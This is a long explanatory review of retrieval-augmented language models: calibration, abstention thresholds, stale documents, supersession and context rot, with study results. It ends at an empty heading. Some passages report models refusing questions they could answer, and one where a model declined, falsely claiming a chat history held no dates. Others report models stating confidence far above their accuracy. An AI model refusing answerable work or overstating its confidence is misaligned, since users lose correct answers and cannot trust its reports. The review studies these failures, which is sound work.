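If a model could tell how likely its answer was to be right, a program could hold back the doubtful ones. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

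ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence for 60 of them, and 42 of those (70%) are right. It states 50% for the other 40, and 18 (45%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured average expected calibration errors (ECEs) above 0.4 in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered from real search results. To find the cause, they sorted passages into four categories and gave two of the models either a gold passage alone or a gold passage with two others from one category. The examples below use the *Parasite* question.

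| Category | Example | Effect on stated confidence when added to a gold passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gold: supports the correct answer | Bong was born in 1969 | (baseline) |
| Counterfactual: supports a wrong answer | Bong was born in 1959 | About the same |
| Relevant: on topic, but without enough information to answer | *Parasite* won an award in 2019 | Rose |
| Irrelevant: unrelated to the question | A shop's shipping page | Rose |

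All three additions made calibration worse, and counterfactual passages worsened it most. These passages gave the models contradictory evidence, but the models still committed to one answer about as confidently as before. Irrelevant passages raised confidence, although they should have made no difference. A language model wrote the added passages, so real search results might have a different effect.

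Those controlled tests always included a gold passage. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, also tested small models with ten passages that all lacked the answer. The models became overconfident in the answers they gave, but they also refused too often. Qwen2.5-7B refused 35.5% of the questions it could answer from memory, but none of them when it received no passages. Replacing one of the ten passages with a supporting one ended these refusals and greatly improved calibration.

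The overconfidence finding depends on how one measures confidence. Zhou and colleagues measured it mainly by how often 16 repeated answers agreed. When they asked Llama to state its confidence on English questions, its scores were better with ten unhelpful passages than with none, for all four prompts they tried.

In larger models, web search has made stated confidence less reliable. *Look It Up* (2025) compared ECE with and without search on a fixed set of questions:

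| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Overall accuracy rose with search, but confidence rose too much. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) suggests that this happens because a web search nearly always returns something, and nothing in the results indicates that the model's answer is wrong. Running faulty code, by contrast, often produces an error message. Search doesn't always cause overconfidence. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting, cites earlier work by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions.

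### Choosing which questions to answer

Whether a doubtful answer is worth giving depends on the cost of an error. Do Rosario and colleagues award 1 point for a correct answer, subtract k points for a wrong one and give 0 for an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

p > k / (k + 1)

They set k to 4, so a system should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. With ordinary accuracy scores, k is 0, so any guess is worthwhile.

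This rule needs the real probability that an answer is right, and a model's stated confidence can be far from it. In *BrowseConf* (2025), web agents that stated 90% to 94% confidence on hard search questions were right at most 53% of the time. At k = 4, such answers would lose about 1.35 points each on average. But accuracy still rose with stated confidence, from close to zero below 70% to more than twice the average above 95%. A builder can therefore use test questions to find the level of stated confidence at which answers become reliable enough.

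In the selective generation method designed by Joren and colleagues, one model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient, and the answering model rates its own confidence. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past results, combines the two into an estimate of the risk that the answer is wrong. If the risk is above a chosen threshold, the system abstains. Among the questions the system answered, the share answered correctly was 2% to 10% higher than with a threshold on confidence alone. The sufficiency label did not improve results for Gemma on Musique, where overall accuracy was only 18.4%.

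The drawback of a threshold is that the system answers fewer questions, including some it would have got right. Suppose it would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a threshold makes it decline 30, of which 12 would have been correct. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 69% (48 of 70), but users lose 12 correct answers. Making one decision to answer or decline the whole question can also withhold too much, a problem that *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines. If a customer asks how long they have to return an item and who pays the postage, and the policy covers only the deadline, the chatbot should answer the first part and decline the second.

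The sufficiency label can be wrong. Chen and colleagues built RINSE, a small scorer that evaluates the question and passages before the model writes anything. Given one sufficient and one insufficient context from the same example, RINSE ranked the sufficient one higher about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading commercial model and 50% for chance.

Even a perfect sufficiency label would miss a passage with enough evidence to support a wrong answer. In a second condition, Setiawan edited one passage to support a false answer and placed it among four that contained no answer. The small models that had answered 1% or fewer of the questions when evidence was missing answered 41.6% in this condition, despite the same instruction to abstain. Asking them to first consider whether the passages were sufficient reduced this only to 37.8%.

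Setiawan also tried a check that makes the system abstain when its answer from the passages disagrees with a confident closed-book answer. The rate fell to 13.3%, but with good passages the system declined to answer half the questions it had previously answered correctly. If the closed-book answer is missing or weak, the check accepts the answer from the passages, so it would not have stopped the shop's chatbot from repeating the 2023 policy.

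## What happens when a retrieved document used to be true?

A stale document was correct when someone wrote it but no longer applies, like the shop's 2023 returns policy. In most experiments on knowledge conflicts, by contrast, researchers make the document false on purpose. A stale document can reach the context window without any mistake or attack. It may come from an official source and carry a real date, so nothing in its text looks wrong.

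### How often an outdated document overturns a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions whose correct answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally, but official guidance has since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, ending a four-decade doctrine of deference to federal agencies. For each question, the researchers prepared an outdated document and a current one, each consisting of a header with the year and one recommendation from an official source.

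To count only the errors that the document caused, they first asked each model the questions without any document and kept those it answered correctly. Then they added the outdated document and asked again. The poisoning rate is

P = W / E

where E is the number of questions the model answered correctly without retrieval, and W is the number of those it no longer answered correctly with the outdated document. In one condition, for example, Qwen2.5-7B had 51 correct medical answers and lost 39 of them, so P was 39/51, or 76%. Despite the name, this kind of poisoning involves no attacker.

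The losses depended heavily on the prompt's wording. On medical questions, with a plain header and no instruction about how to use the document, Llama-3.1-8B lost 30% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37%. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the losses to 66% and 75%. In each model, adding this instruction made 19 more answers wrong, and none recovered. A header that called the document "most current" raised Qwen's losses to 61% even without the instruction, but had little effect on Llama.

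The main comparison used both the "most current" header and the instruction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each model lost.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 62 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85 | 61 | 25 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 20 | 29 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91 | 35 | 17 | 41 |

These rates, from 17% to 91%, partly reflect instruction-following, because the prompt told the models to prefer the document. With the plain header and no instruction, the two small models lost between 15% and 44% of their correct answers, depending on the domain, which is a better guide to the effect of a stale document by itself. The rates measured with the instruction are still relevant to real systems, because builders often tell models to answer only from the retrieved passages.

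Outdated documents also misled a stronger model, GPT-5.5. Without a document, it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every domain. An outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues do not specify the prompt for this test, but it probably included the instruction used in the main comparison. If so, these errors also partly reflect the model following that instruction.

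Six open models used documents well when the documents were current. When they received the current document for each of the 87 medical questions, with the same instruction, they kept every correct answer and corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had gotten wrong on their own. Such corrections matter most when the advice has changed recently. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 88% to 100% of questions correctly when the medical advice had changed years before their training, but only 61% to 90% when it had changed recently.

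Real pages are longer than one recommendation and often contain the right answer as well. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (Özer and Yıldız, 2025) used old versions of Wikipedia pages to ask questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. The pages typically mention several teams from different years. Given retrieved chunks of these pages, three open models failed on 8% to 19% of the questions they had answered correctly without them. Given the whole page, they failed on 15% to 24%. These losses are smaller than the ones Ahmed's group found, perhaps because the text usually contained the correct answer too.

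### The same document on two dates

Whether a stale document gives the right answer depends on when someone asks. Ahmed and colleagues call this temporal applicability, and tested it on 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old advice stopped applying. They gave each model the same document, question and two answer options twice, changing only the evaluation date, which is the date the answer had to be correct for. The old answer was correct only on the earlier date.

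The measure is the applicability gap:

G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

where R is the percentage of cases in which the model chooses the old answer. A model that always switches correctly scores 100, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. In one version of the prompt, the model saw only the dates. In the other two, a sentence or a small table also stated when the evidence stopped applying.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
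|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The models barely changed their answers when given dates alone. When given an explicit end date, the two large models switched almost every time, while the small ones still failed in most cases. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply a rule about validity but don't reliably infer it from ordinary dates.

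The low scores in the first column partly reflect missing information, not just poor reasoning. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force in 2026, or it may have lapsed in 2016. The publication date doesn't show which, so a model would need to have learned about the reversal in training, and Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023. With the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. A system that stores only publication dates therefore lacks the information that helped the large models most.

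Recognizing that a document is out of date doesn't always stop a model from following it. When Ahmed's group asked Llama-3.1-8B to label each medical recommendation, it labeled all 87 outdated ones as superseded. Yet in the answering test with the instruction, the same outdated recommendations led it to change 35 of 53 correct answers to wrong ones. Its labels didn't separate outdated from current recommendations very well, since it also labeled 39 of the 87 current ones as superseded. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) found that smaller models rarely detect a conflict between facts from different times, while larger ones detect it but fail to act on their own judgment that the fact can change.

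Ahmed and colleagues also used activation patching on the two large models. They ran a model on the prompt with the earlier evaluation date, copied its internal numbers at the position of that date, and pasted them into a run on the prompt with the later date. They did this for up to 20 questions per model on which the model had switched answers correctly. Patching moved the preference back toward the old answer by 23.1 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.8 in Llama-3.1-70B. Logits are the scores from which a model calculates probabilities, and a shift of 7.8 multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2,500. Patching at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, had almost no effect.

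The size of that shift is less surprising than it looks, because Ahmed and colleagues copied the numbers at the start of the network, where the two runs differ only in the date. The transplant is therefore close to retyping the date in the prompt. The path the date takes to the position from which the model answers is more informative. Most of the date's effect arrived there in later layers, by layer 39 in Llama and layer 63 in Qwen, and attention heads contributed to it before the feedforward layers did. The same heads also helped the models compare ordinary dates and check numbers against a threshold, so the researchers found no dedicated mechanism for detecting staleness. The models seem to use a general ability to compare, which would explain why they need an end date to compare with.

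### When the old and new versions are both retrieved

A search often returns both the old and current versions of a fact because their wording is similar. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an obsolete statement when the current one is also in the window. They gave the model a list of numbered statements and told it in the prompt that a higher number meant a newer fact. For example, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd.

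For each of 74 questions, the researchers built two contexts of four statements. One contained the latest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the obsolete statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. This replacement lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 100% to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the obsolete answer. Since both contexts had the same number of statements, competition for attention in a longer context can't explain the difference.

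The age of the statement may not explain it either. Beaumarchais did write the play, and the newer statements in this test were often false in the real world, so the obsolete answer tended to match the model's parametric memory. Earlier experiments showed that one agreeing passage can bring a model back to the answer it learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the effect of a statement's age from the effect of its agreement with the model's memory. In practice the two often occur together, because a model trained before a change has usually learned the old version.

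*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used facts that the models mostly did not know, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. Without any context, Qwen2.5-14B answered 8.8% of the questions correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 24.4%. The paper compared two systems. For each of the 468 test questions, both ranked the same statement first, and it was almost always the current one. One system had kept older versions, which filled some of the next four places, while the other had overwritten them.

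| | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Old versions kept, no dates shown | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Old versions overwritten, no dates shown | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Old versions kept, years shown | 98.3% | 95.7% |

Without dates, the models had two contradictory statements and no stated reason to prefer either, so the retrieved context was insufficient in the sense Joren's group defined. Printing the year beside each statement fixed almost all of this.

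That result seems to contradict the finding of Ahmed's group that dates alone change little, but the tests differed. Murshed's models had both versions in the window, so they could pick the one with the later date. Ahmed's models had only the old version and could not tell from its date that a replacement existed. Dates are therefore most useful when the search also finds the newer version. Even then they may not be enough, since the numbering in Poikarayil's test gave the same kind of information and Qwen2.5-7B still chose the obsolete answer more than half the time.

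The order of the passages also matters, and the best order differs between models. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The prompt gave the current date and each passage's date, and told the model to prioritize recent information. With a current and an outdated passage, Llama-3.1-70B answered 90% of the questions correctly when the newer passage came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen2.5-7B did better when the newer passage came last, answering 70% correctly, compared with 42% when it came first. Murshed saw a similar preference in Qwen2.5-14B. Sorting the results by date raised the share of questions with the current statement in first place from 46% to 93%, but the model's accuracy fell from 56% to 33%. When Murshed reversed the order of the passages, sorting by date improved accuracy.

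Outdated passages also lowered accuracy more than passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B answered about 93% of the questions correctly when the current passage came with two to six of these unhelpful passages, but 83% when it came with a single outdated one. When the search found only the outdated passage, the models gave more wrong answers than when it found neither version, because with neither they more often said they did not know.

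Newer models handle outdated pages better, at least when the current evidence is also present and the pages have dates. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on 144 questions about changing facts. It answered 70.8% correctly from the right evidence alone and 64.6% when they added outdated web pages. Qwen3.8-27B also lost about 6 points. The losses were considerably larger when the added pages were newer than the right one.

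### Why "newest wins" is a poor rule

An obvious remedy is to rank newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues took the four chunks most similar to the question and reranked them with the formula

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

where recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term is 1 if the text contains explicit language about replacing an earlier version, and 0 otherwise. If the shop's two returns policies marked the ends of that range, the 2026 version would beat the 2023 one by 0.915 to 0.43.

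The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on medical and legal questions, with a collection containing two outdated documents for every current one. When the dates were accurate, reranking reduced the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate on legal questions, for example, fell from 70% to 61%. The rates still remained high, at 53% to 61% across all four comparisons. Without dates, the changes were small, and one result got slightly worse. With incorrect dates, the reranker never selected the current document, which made it worse than ordinary search.

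A preference for new documents can also push out useful ones. When Ouyang and colleagues added an age penalty to a search engine, the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, tested a simpler approach, sorting the search results purely by date. On 130 changes from software projects, this gave an accuracy of 51%, compared with 62% for ordinary retrieval. The model attempted only 72 of the questions, probably because recent statements about other subjects had displaced the relevant ones.

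Dates are also easy to change without changing the content. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, put invented publication dates in front of passages and asked seven language models to rank them by relevance. All seven moved passages with recent dates up the list. Individual passages shifted by as many as 95 places out of 100, although the average shift was only about 2 places for GPT-4o and 5 for Llama 3 8B. Someone can fix a typo on an old web page and give it a new "last updated" date, and a reranker with this bias would then rank the page higher.

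An accurate, recent page may still answer a slightly different question. One example from Hu's group asks who has won the most Album of the Year awards. A 2026 page reports that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, but someone who works behind the scenes holds the record. Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier test sets, almost all the distracting pages were older than the correct one, so a model could score well just by choosing the newest. When they mixed outdated pages with pages, many of them newer, that didn't match the question's exact terms, GPT-5.4-mini's loss rose from 6.3 to 15.3 points.

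They then added two kinds of false claims: old ones with new dates, and invented ones. The loss rose to 27.8 points when the model could see the pages' web addresses, some of which looked suspicious, and to 36.8 when it could not. In another test, they swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, and accuracy fell by 7.3 points, evidently because the models were relying on the dates instead of judging the content.

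The newest document is also the wrong choice when a question is about the past. A lawyer who asks about something a client did in 2022 may need the rule that applied in 2022. The right document is the one that was valid at that time, but a publication date shows only when a document might have become valid.

### Retiring the old version

Another remedy, called supersession, deals with the old version before any search takes place. When a new value arrives, the system removes the old one or marks it as no longer valid. The system must first recognize that two statements are about the same fact, and embedding similarity is a poor guide to that. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared pairs of statements and found an average similarity of 0.81 when the value had changed and 0.80 when the second statement only restated the first. For example, changing a port number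 from 8000 to 8080 alters less of the text than rephrasing the sentence does.

Yadav's system instead splits each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as the service, its port and 8000. If a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system keeps a record of the old value but leaves it out of searches. In four small tests where the model had to answer, ordinary retrieval produced the outdated value for 15% to 40% of the questions, and Yadav's system for 0% to 3%. Yadav's company makes the system, and the tests used simple template sentences with one value each.

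Ordinary writing is harder to split this way, partly because people shorten names. Murshed tested a system that recognized subjects by their full names. When every statement used the full name, the system put the current fact first for 97% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 17%. A system that could match partial names reached 71%, and applying the same matching to the question raised this to 83%.

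Graphiti, a system that stores facts as a network, correctly marked most old facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. When Murshed changed the search to use them, the accuracy of the answers rose from 59% to 89%. In a test of another method, ERASE, a language model decided which stored facts to edit or delete. With a small model, the search results contained no version of the relevant fact for 13% of the questions, because the model had also deleted facts unrelated to the new information. Marking a fact as invalid is safer than deleting it, because a system can undo a mistaken mark and auditors may need the history.

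But including a value's history in the context can mislead a model. Yadav gave a 7-billion-parameter model either the current value alone or a sentence of the form "was A; is now B". Accuracy fell from 95% with the current value alone to 85% with the sentence, even though the sentence identifies the current value. As in the date experiment by Ahmed's group, a small model often failed to use an explicit statement about validity.

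If both versions reach the window, the system can list the matching values first and choose between them in a separate step. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, asked GPT-4o-mini to list every retrieved value that matched the question, with its version number, and not to choose between them. A short program then picked the value with the highest number. On numbered statements like those in Poikarayil's test, this raised average accuracy from 67.2% to 78.0%. Accuracy was still 76.0% when the model also chose from the finished list, so most of the gain came from listing the values before choosing. The method did not help with chat histories, where it got 26 of 45 questions right, compared with 29 when the model answered directly. It also has the weaknesses of "newest wins", since it applies that rule at the end.

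### When an old fact comes back

Suppose a project changes a setting from A to B, and later the memory system reads A again. The project may have gone back to A, or an agent may have opened an old file. Yadav proves that a system can't tell these cases apart if it has only the values and the order in which they arrived. In both cases the sequence is A, B, A, so the system must give the same answer, but the correct answer is A in the first case and B in the second. A better language model wouldn't solve this, because the necessary information is missing.

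Yadav measured the effect on the 130 software changes. The system that retires old values answered 98.5% of the questions correctly at first. After it read all the old statements a second time, it treated them as new changes and its accuracy fell to 10.8%. Sorting by date did even worse, at 6.9%. A rule that never reactivates a retired value brought accuracy back to 97.7%, but it would miss a genuine return to a retired value, such as a court reinstating an earlier doctrine. To handle both cases, the system needs a trusted record of the change, such as an entry in the project's change log, in addition to a document that mentions the value.

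When no such record exists yet, the system can store the disagreement. *MoM* (2026), a study of memory for AI agents, used pairs of reports that placed the same object in different locations, with no sign of which was newer or more reliable. One design stored both locations and reported the conflict in every answer until a later check settled it. After the check, this design answered 97.9% of the questions correctly. A model that reread all the raw reports for each question also noticed most of the conflicts, but it answered only 57.1% correctly after the check. A store that keeps only the latest report always gives one confident answer, which is right only by chance before the check.

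## Does a longer or more crowded context make answers worse?

Besides stale documents, a search returns passages that don't contain the answer, and these take up room in the context window. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that models become less accurate as the context grows, a decline now called context rot. They disagree about whether the cause is length itself or text that resembles the evidence. A builder should send the model less text if the cause is length, but if it is resemblance, removing the similar passages matters more than reducing the total amount.

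### Early measurements

The effect of where evidence sits in a long context seems to depend on the task. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models used evidence less well when it was near the middle. For *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, ran a similar test. It hid one sentence at 11 different depths in long collections of essays or scientific papers, asked 18 models about it, and found that depth made no notable difference. Position did matter when the models had to copy out a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. They put the different word in the right place most often when it came near the start. Position effects also depend on the model, since Llama and Qwen did best with opposite orders of current and outdated passages.

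Longer inputs lowered accuracy in all of Chroma's experiments. In one, the models answered questions about a user's past chats, given either the relevant parts alone (about 300 tokens) or the full history (about 113,000). Every model did better with the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, mostly because they abstained when given the full history. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to say how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, wrongly stating that the history gave no dates.

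Chroma also tested the effect of adding sentences that nearly match the question. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the answer hidden in the context was to write every week. One near match was a college professor's advice to write every day. Adding one near match lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. The harm grew as the context got longer.

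These results don't separate the two explanations, because a longer collection of essays also contains more sentences that look relevant.

### Evidence that length alone does damage

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a longer context makes answers worse even when models can find the evidence in it. They took short problems in math, general knowledge and programming, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as with no filler, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. Du and colleagues reported losses of 13.9% to 85% across their experiments.

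Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. One problem set x1 to 100, x2 equal to x1, and x3 equal to x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly gave x2 as 100, then replied that it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2. When the researchers moved the facts directly next to the question and put the spaces before both, Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20%.

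In their last test, Du and colleagues masked all the filler so that the model's attention heads ignored it. A transformer also tracks each token's position, and the masked tokens still counted as positions. The model therefore had the same words to work from as in the short problem, but the question was 30,000 positions further from the facts. The table gives accuracy without filler, in percent, and the change in percentage points with 30,000 masked tokens.

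| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Change | Mistral-7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 numbers from a list of 50 | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School math | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Longer contexts hurt closed models less. Du and colleagues could test these models only with filler left visible to the model. When the filler was blank spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the adding task at any length. On school math, GPT-4o lost about 7 points, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.

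Du and colleagues propose a remedy that shortens the prompt. The model first recites the relevant facts from the long context. A program then starts a new prompt that contains only the recited facts and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the context, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school math from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about a set of documents. The new prompt removes both the essays' content and their length, so the gain doesn't show which of the two had lowered accuracy. The method also depends on accurate recitation. On the document questions, it made the open models less accurate because they failed to pick out the right evidence.

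### Evidence that competing statements do the damage

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) held the context length fixed and changed the content. Each context contained one sentence of evidence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ended by asking for the river's code. The rest was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or look-alike sentences that gave codes for nouns drawn at random from a list of 51. Some of the look-alikes named the river again but gave it a different code. Such competing statements look like the evidence but give a different answer.

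With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. With look-alike sentences in the same positions, it was right 11% to 21% of the time at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Look-alikes that also gave the river a code caused nearly all of this drop. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models that Liu tested were right 97% to 100% of the time when no other sentence gave the river a code, and 25% to 52% of the time when at least one did. Look-alikes about other nouns made almost no difference.

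Part of the drop comes from the test's design. When two sentences give the river different codes and nothing marks either as correct, the context is insufficient to determine the answer. A 32,000-token context contained about 50 rival codes on average, so a perfect reader who had to guess among them would be right about 2% of the time. Low accuracy in this test therefore doesn't indicate poor reading. The test does show that a model can easily find one sentence in 32,000 tokens of neutral text.

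Liu measures the damage as a loss:

loss = log(p_short / p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct code, and p_short is that probability when the evidence stands alone. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Splitting the probability evenly between two codes would cost log 2, or 0.69 nats. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 nats with one rival, so it did worse than an even split. It apparently tended to commit to one code or the other, much as the models in earlier experiments chose an answer when their passages disagreed.

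### The attention-share formula

Liu's explanation is that the rivals draw attention away from the evidence. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share that goes to the evidence is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where s* is the score of the evidence and the sum runs over the scores sⱼ of everything else. Suppose the evidence scores 5 and each of 1,000 filler tokens scores −4. Since exp(5) is about 148.4 and exp(−4) about 0.0183, the evidence keeps

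148.4 / (148.4 + 1,000 × 0.0183) = 89%

Now add three rivals that also score 5:

148.4 / (4 × 148.4 + 1,000 × 0.0183) = 24%

Each rival takes as much attention as about 8,100 of the filler tokens.

Under this formula, though, length alone can still reduce the evidence's share. With 32,000 filler tokens scored at −4 and no rivals, the evidence would keep only 20%. If the filler scored −8, the evidence would keep 93%. The effect of length therefore depends on how low a model scores irrelevant text, which has to be measured.

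Liu measured the share of attention on the evidence in the eight attention heads that focused most on it when it stood alone. The share was 51% to 77% in the short context, depending on the model, and 17% to 31% among look-alike sentences. Across 126,473 trials with contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, this share (as the logarithm of 1/a*) accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while the logarithm of length accounted for 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until the share fell to about 35%, and then its losses rose steeply. Liu did not alter the attention directly, so the results show that a low share predicts errors but not that it causes them.

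### The objection to masking

Liu repeated the masking test on general-knowledge questions and found a loss there too, of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. But in the secret-code task, masking the text did more harm than leaving it visible. The table shows the median loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens.

| Text around the evidence | Loss (nats) | Probability of the correct code, compared with evidence alone |
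|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, visible | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| The same numbers, masked | 1.20 | 30% |
| Look-alike sentences | 4.76 | 0.9% |

Masked text, which the model can't attend to, should not distract it more than text it can attend to. Liu attributes the loss to the long gap in positions, which the model never encountered in training. If Liu is right, masking measures how a model performs on an unusual input rather than the effect of an ordinary long document. Du and colleagues similarly link the drop in their own result to a position bias that models acquire in training.

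This objection does not apply to all their evidence. The essays in their first experiment were visible, and nothing in an essay competes with the values in a list of numbers, yet accuracy still fell. Liu also found that some visible filler is harmful. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Liu accepts that length may still impair reasoning and did not test visible filler on those questions beyond 4,096 tokens. The main experiments used one artificial task and models with at most 3 billion weights.

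The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of context length depends on the task. Models seem to lose little accuracy when looking up a stated fact in a long neutral context. Small models, at least, may lose considerably more when working something out from facts that are far away, and a RAG system often has to do both.

### Long search sessions

In agentic retrieval, the window also fills with the model's own failed attempts. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) tested four flagship open-weight models on hard search questions, with room for about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Accuracy dropped sharply as the sessions grew. Errors in short sessions were more often confident wrong answers, but in long sessions the models mostly gave up or gave a wrong answer while expressing uncertainty in their reasoning, well before the window was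 full. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its sessions in one of these two ways and Qwen3.5-397B ended 53.4%.

Hard questions take longer, so a long session could just mean that the question was hard. To check this, Xia and colleagues ran each question five times. Even on questions the model usually got right, its failed attempts often ended with it giving up or giving a wrong answer it was unsure of. Among sessions of similar length, these endings were generally more frequent when more of the steps had made no progress. Telling the models to keep searching had almost no effect, lowering GLM-4.7's rate only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

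Removing old material from the context worked better. On a version of the test with a fixed document collection, deleting all but the latest search results raised GLM-4.7's accuracy from 65.6% to 80.2%. On the open web, replacing a long history with a summary raised it from 33.8% to 49.0%. With the summary, GLM-4.7 almost never gave up, but 41.6% of its sessions ended without an answer, mostly because it ran out of turns. It also made more than twice as many tool calls, so much of the benefit seems to come from the additional searching that a shorter context encourages.

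### Near-identical documents

Look-alike sentences about other nouns did little harm in Liu's test, but real documents can be harder to tell apart. Seekr, an AI company, tested two models on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, which have nearly the same wording every year. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports the results:

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
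|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The second row is the better test of crowding because the correct statement was in the window and the others covered different years, so the question still had a definite answer. The models still seem to have taken some answers from the wrong year. Out of 80 questions, Llama answered eight fewer correctly and Qwen four fewer, which is too few for a precise estimate. Most of the much larger drop in the third row came from the search selecting the wrong statement. Seekr also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software that scores how much each source influenced an answer, as Seekr's *The Hallucination Tax* explains.

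*FinanceComplexQA* (2026) independently reports the same kind of mistake on financial documents, where many failures occur after a system has found partly relevant evidence. The model may find the right table but read the wrong row, or find a paragraph about the right company but miss the period it covers. Table headers, captions and footnotes often determine what a number means, so splitting a document into chunks can make these errors more likely if it separates a number from the heading that gives its year.

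### How many chunks to retrieve

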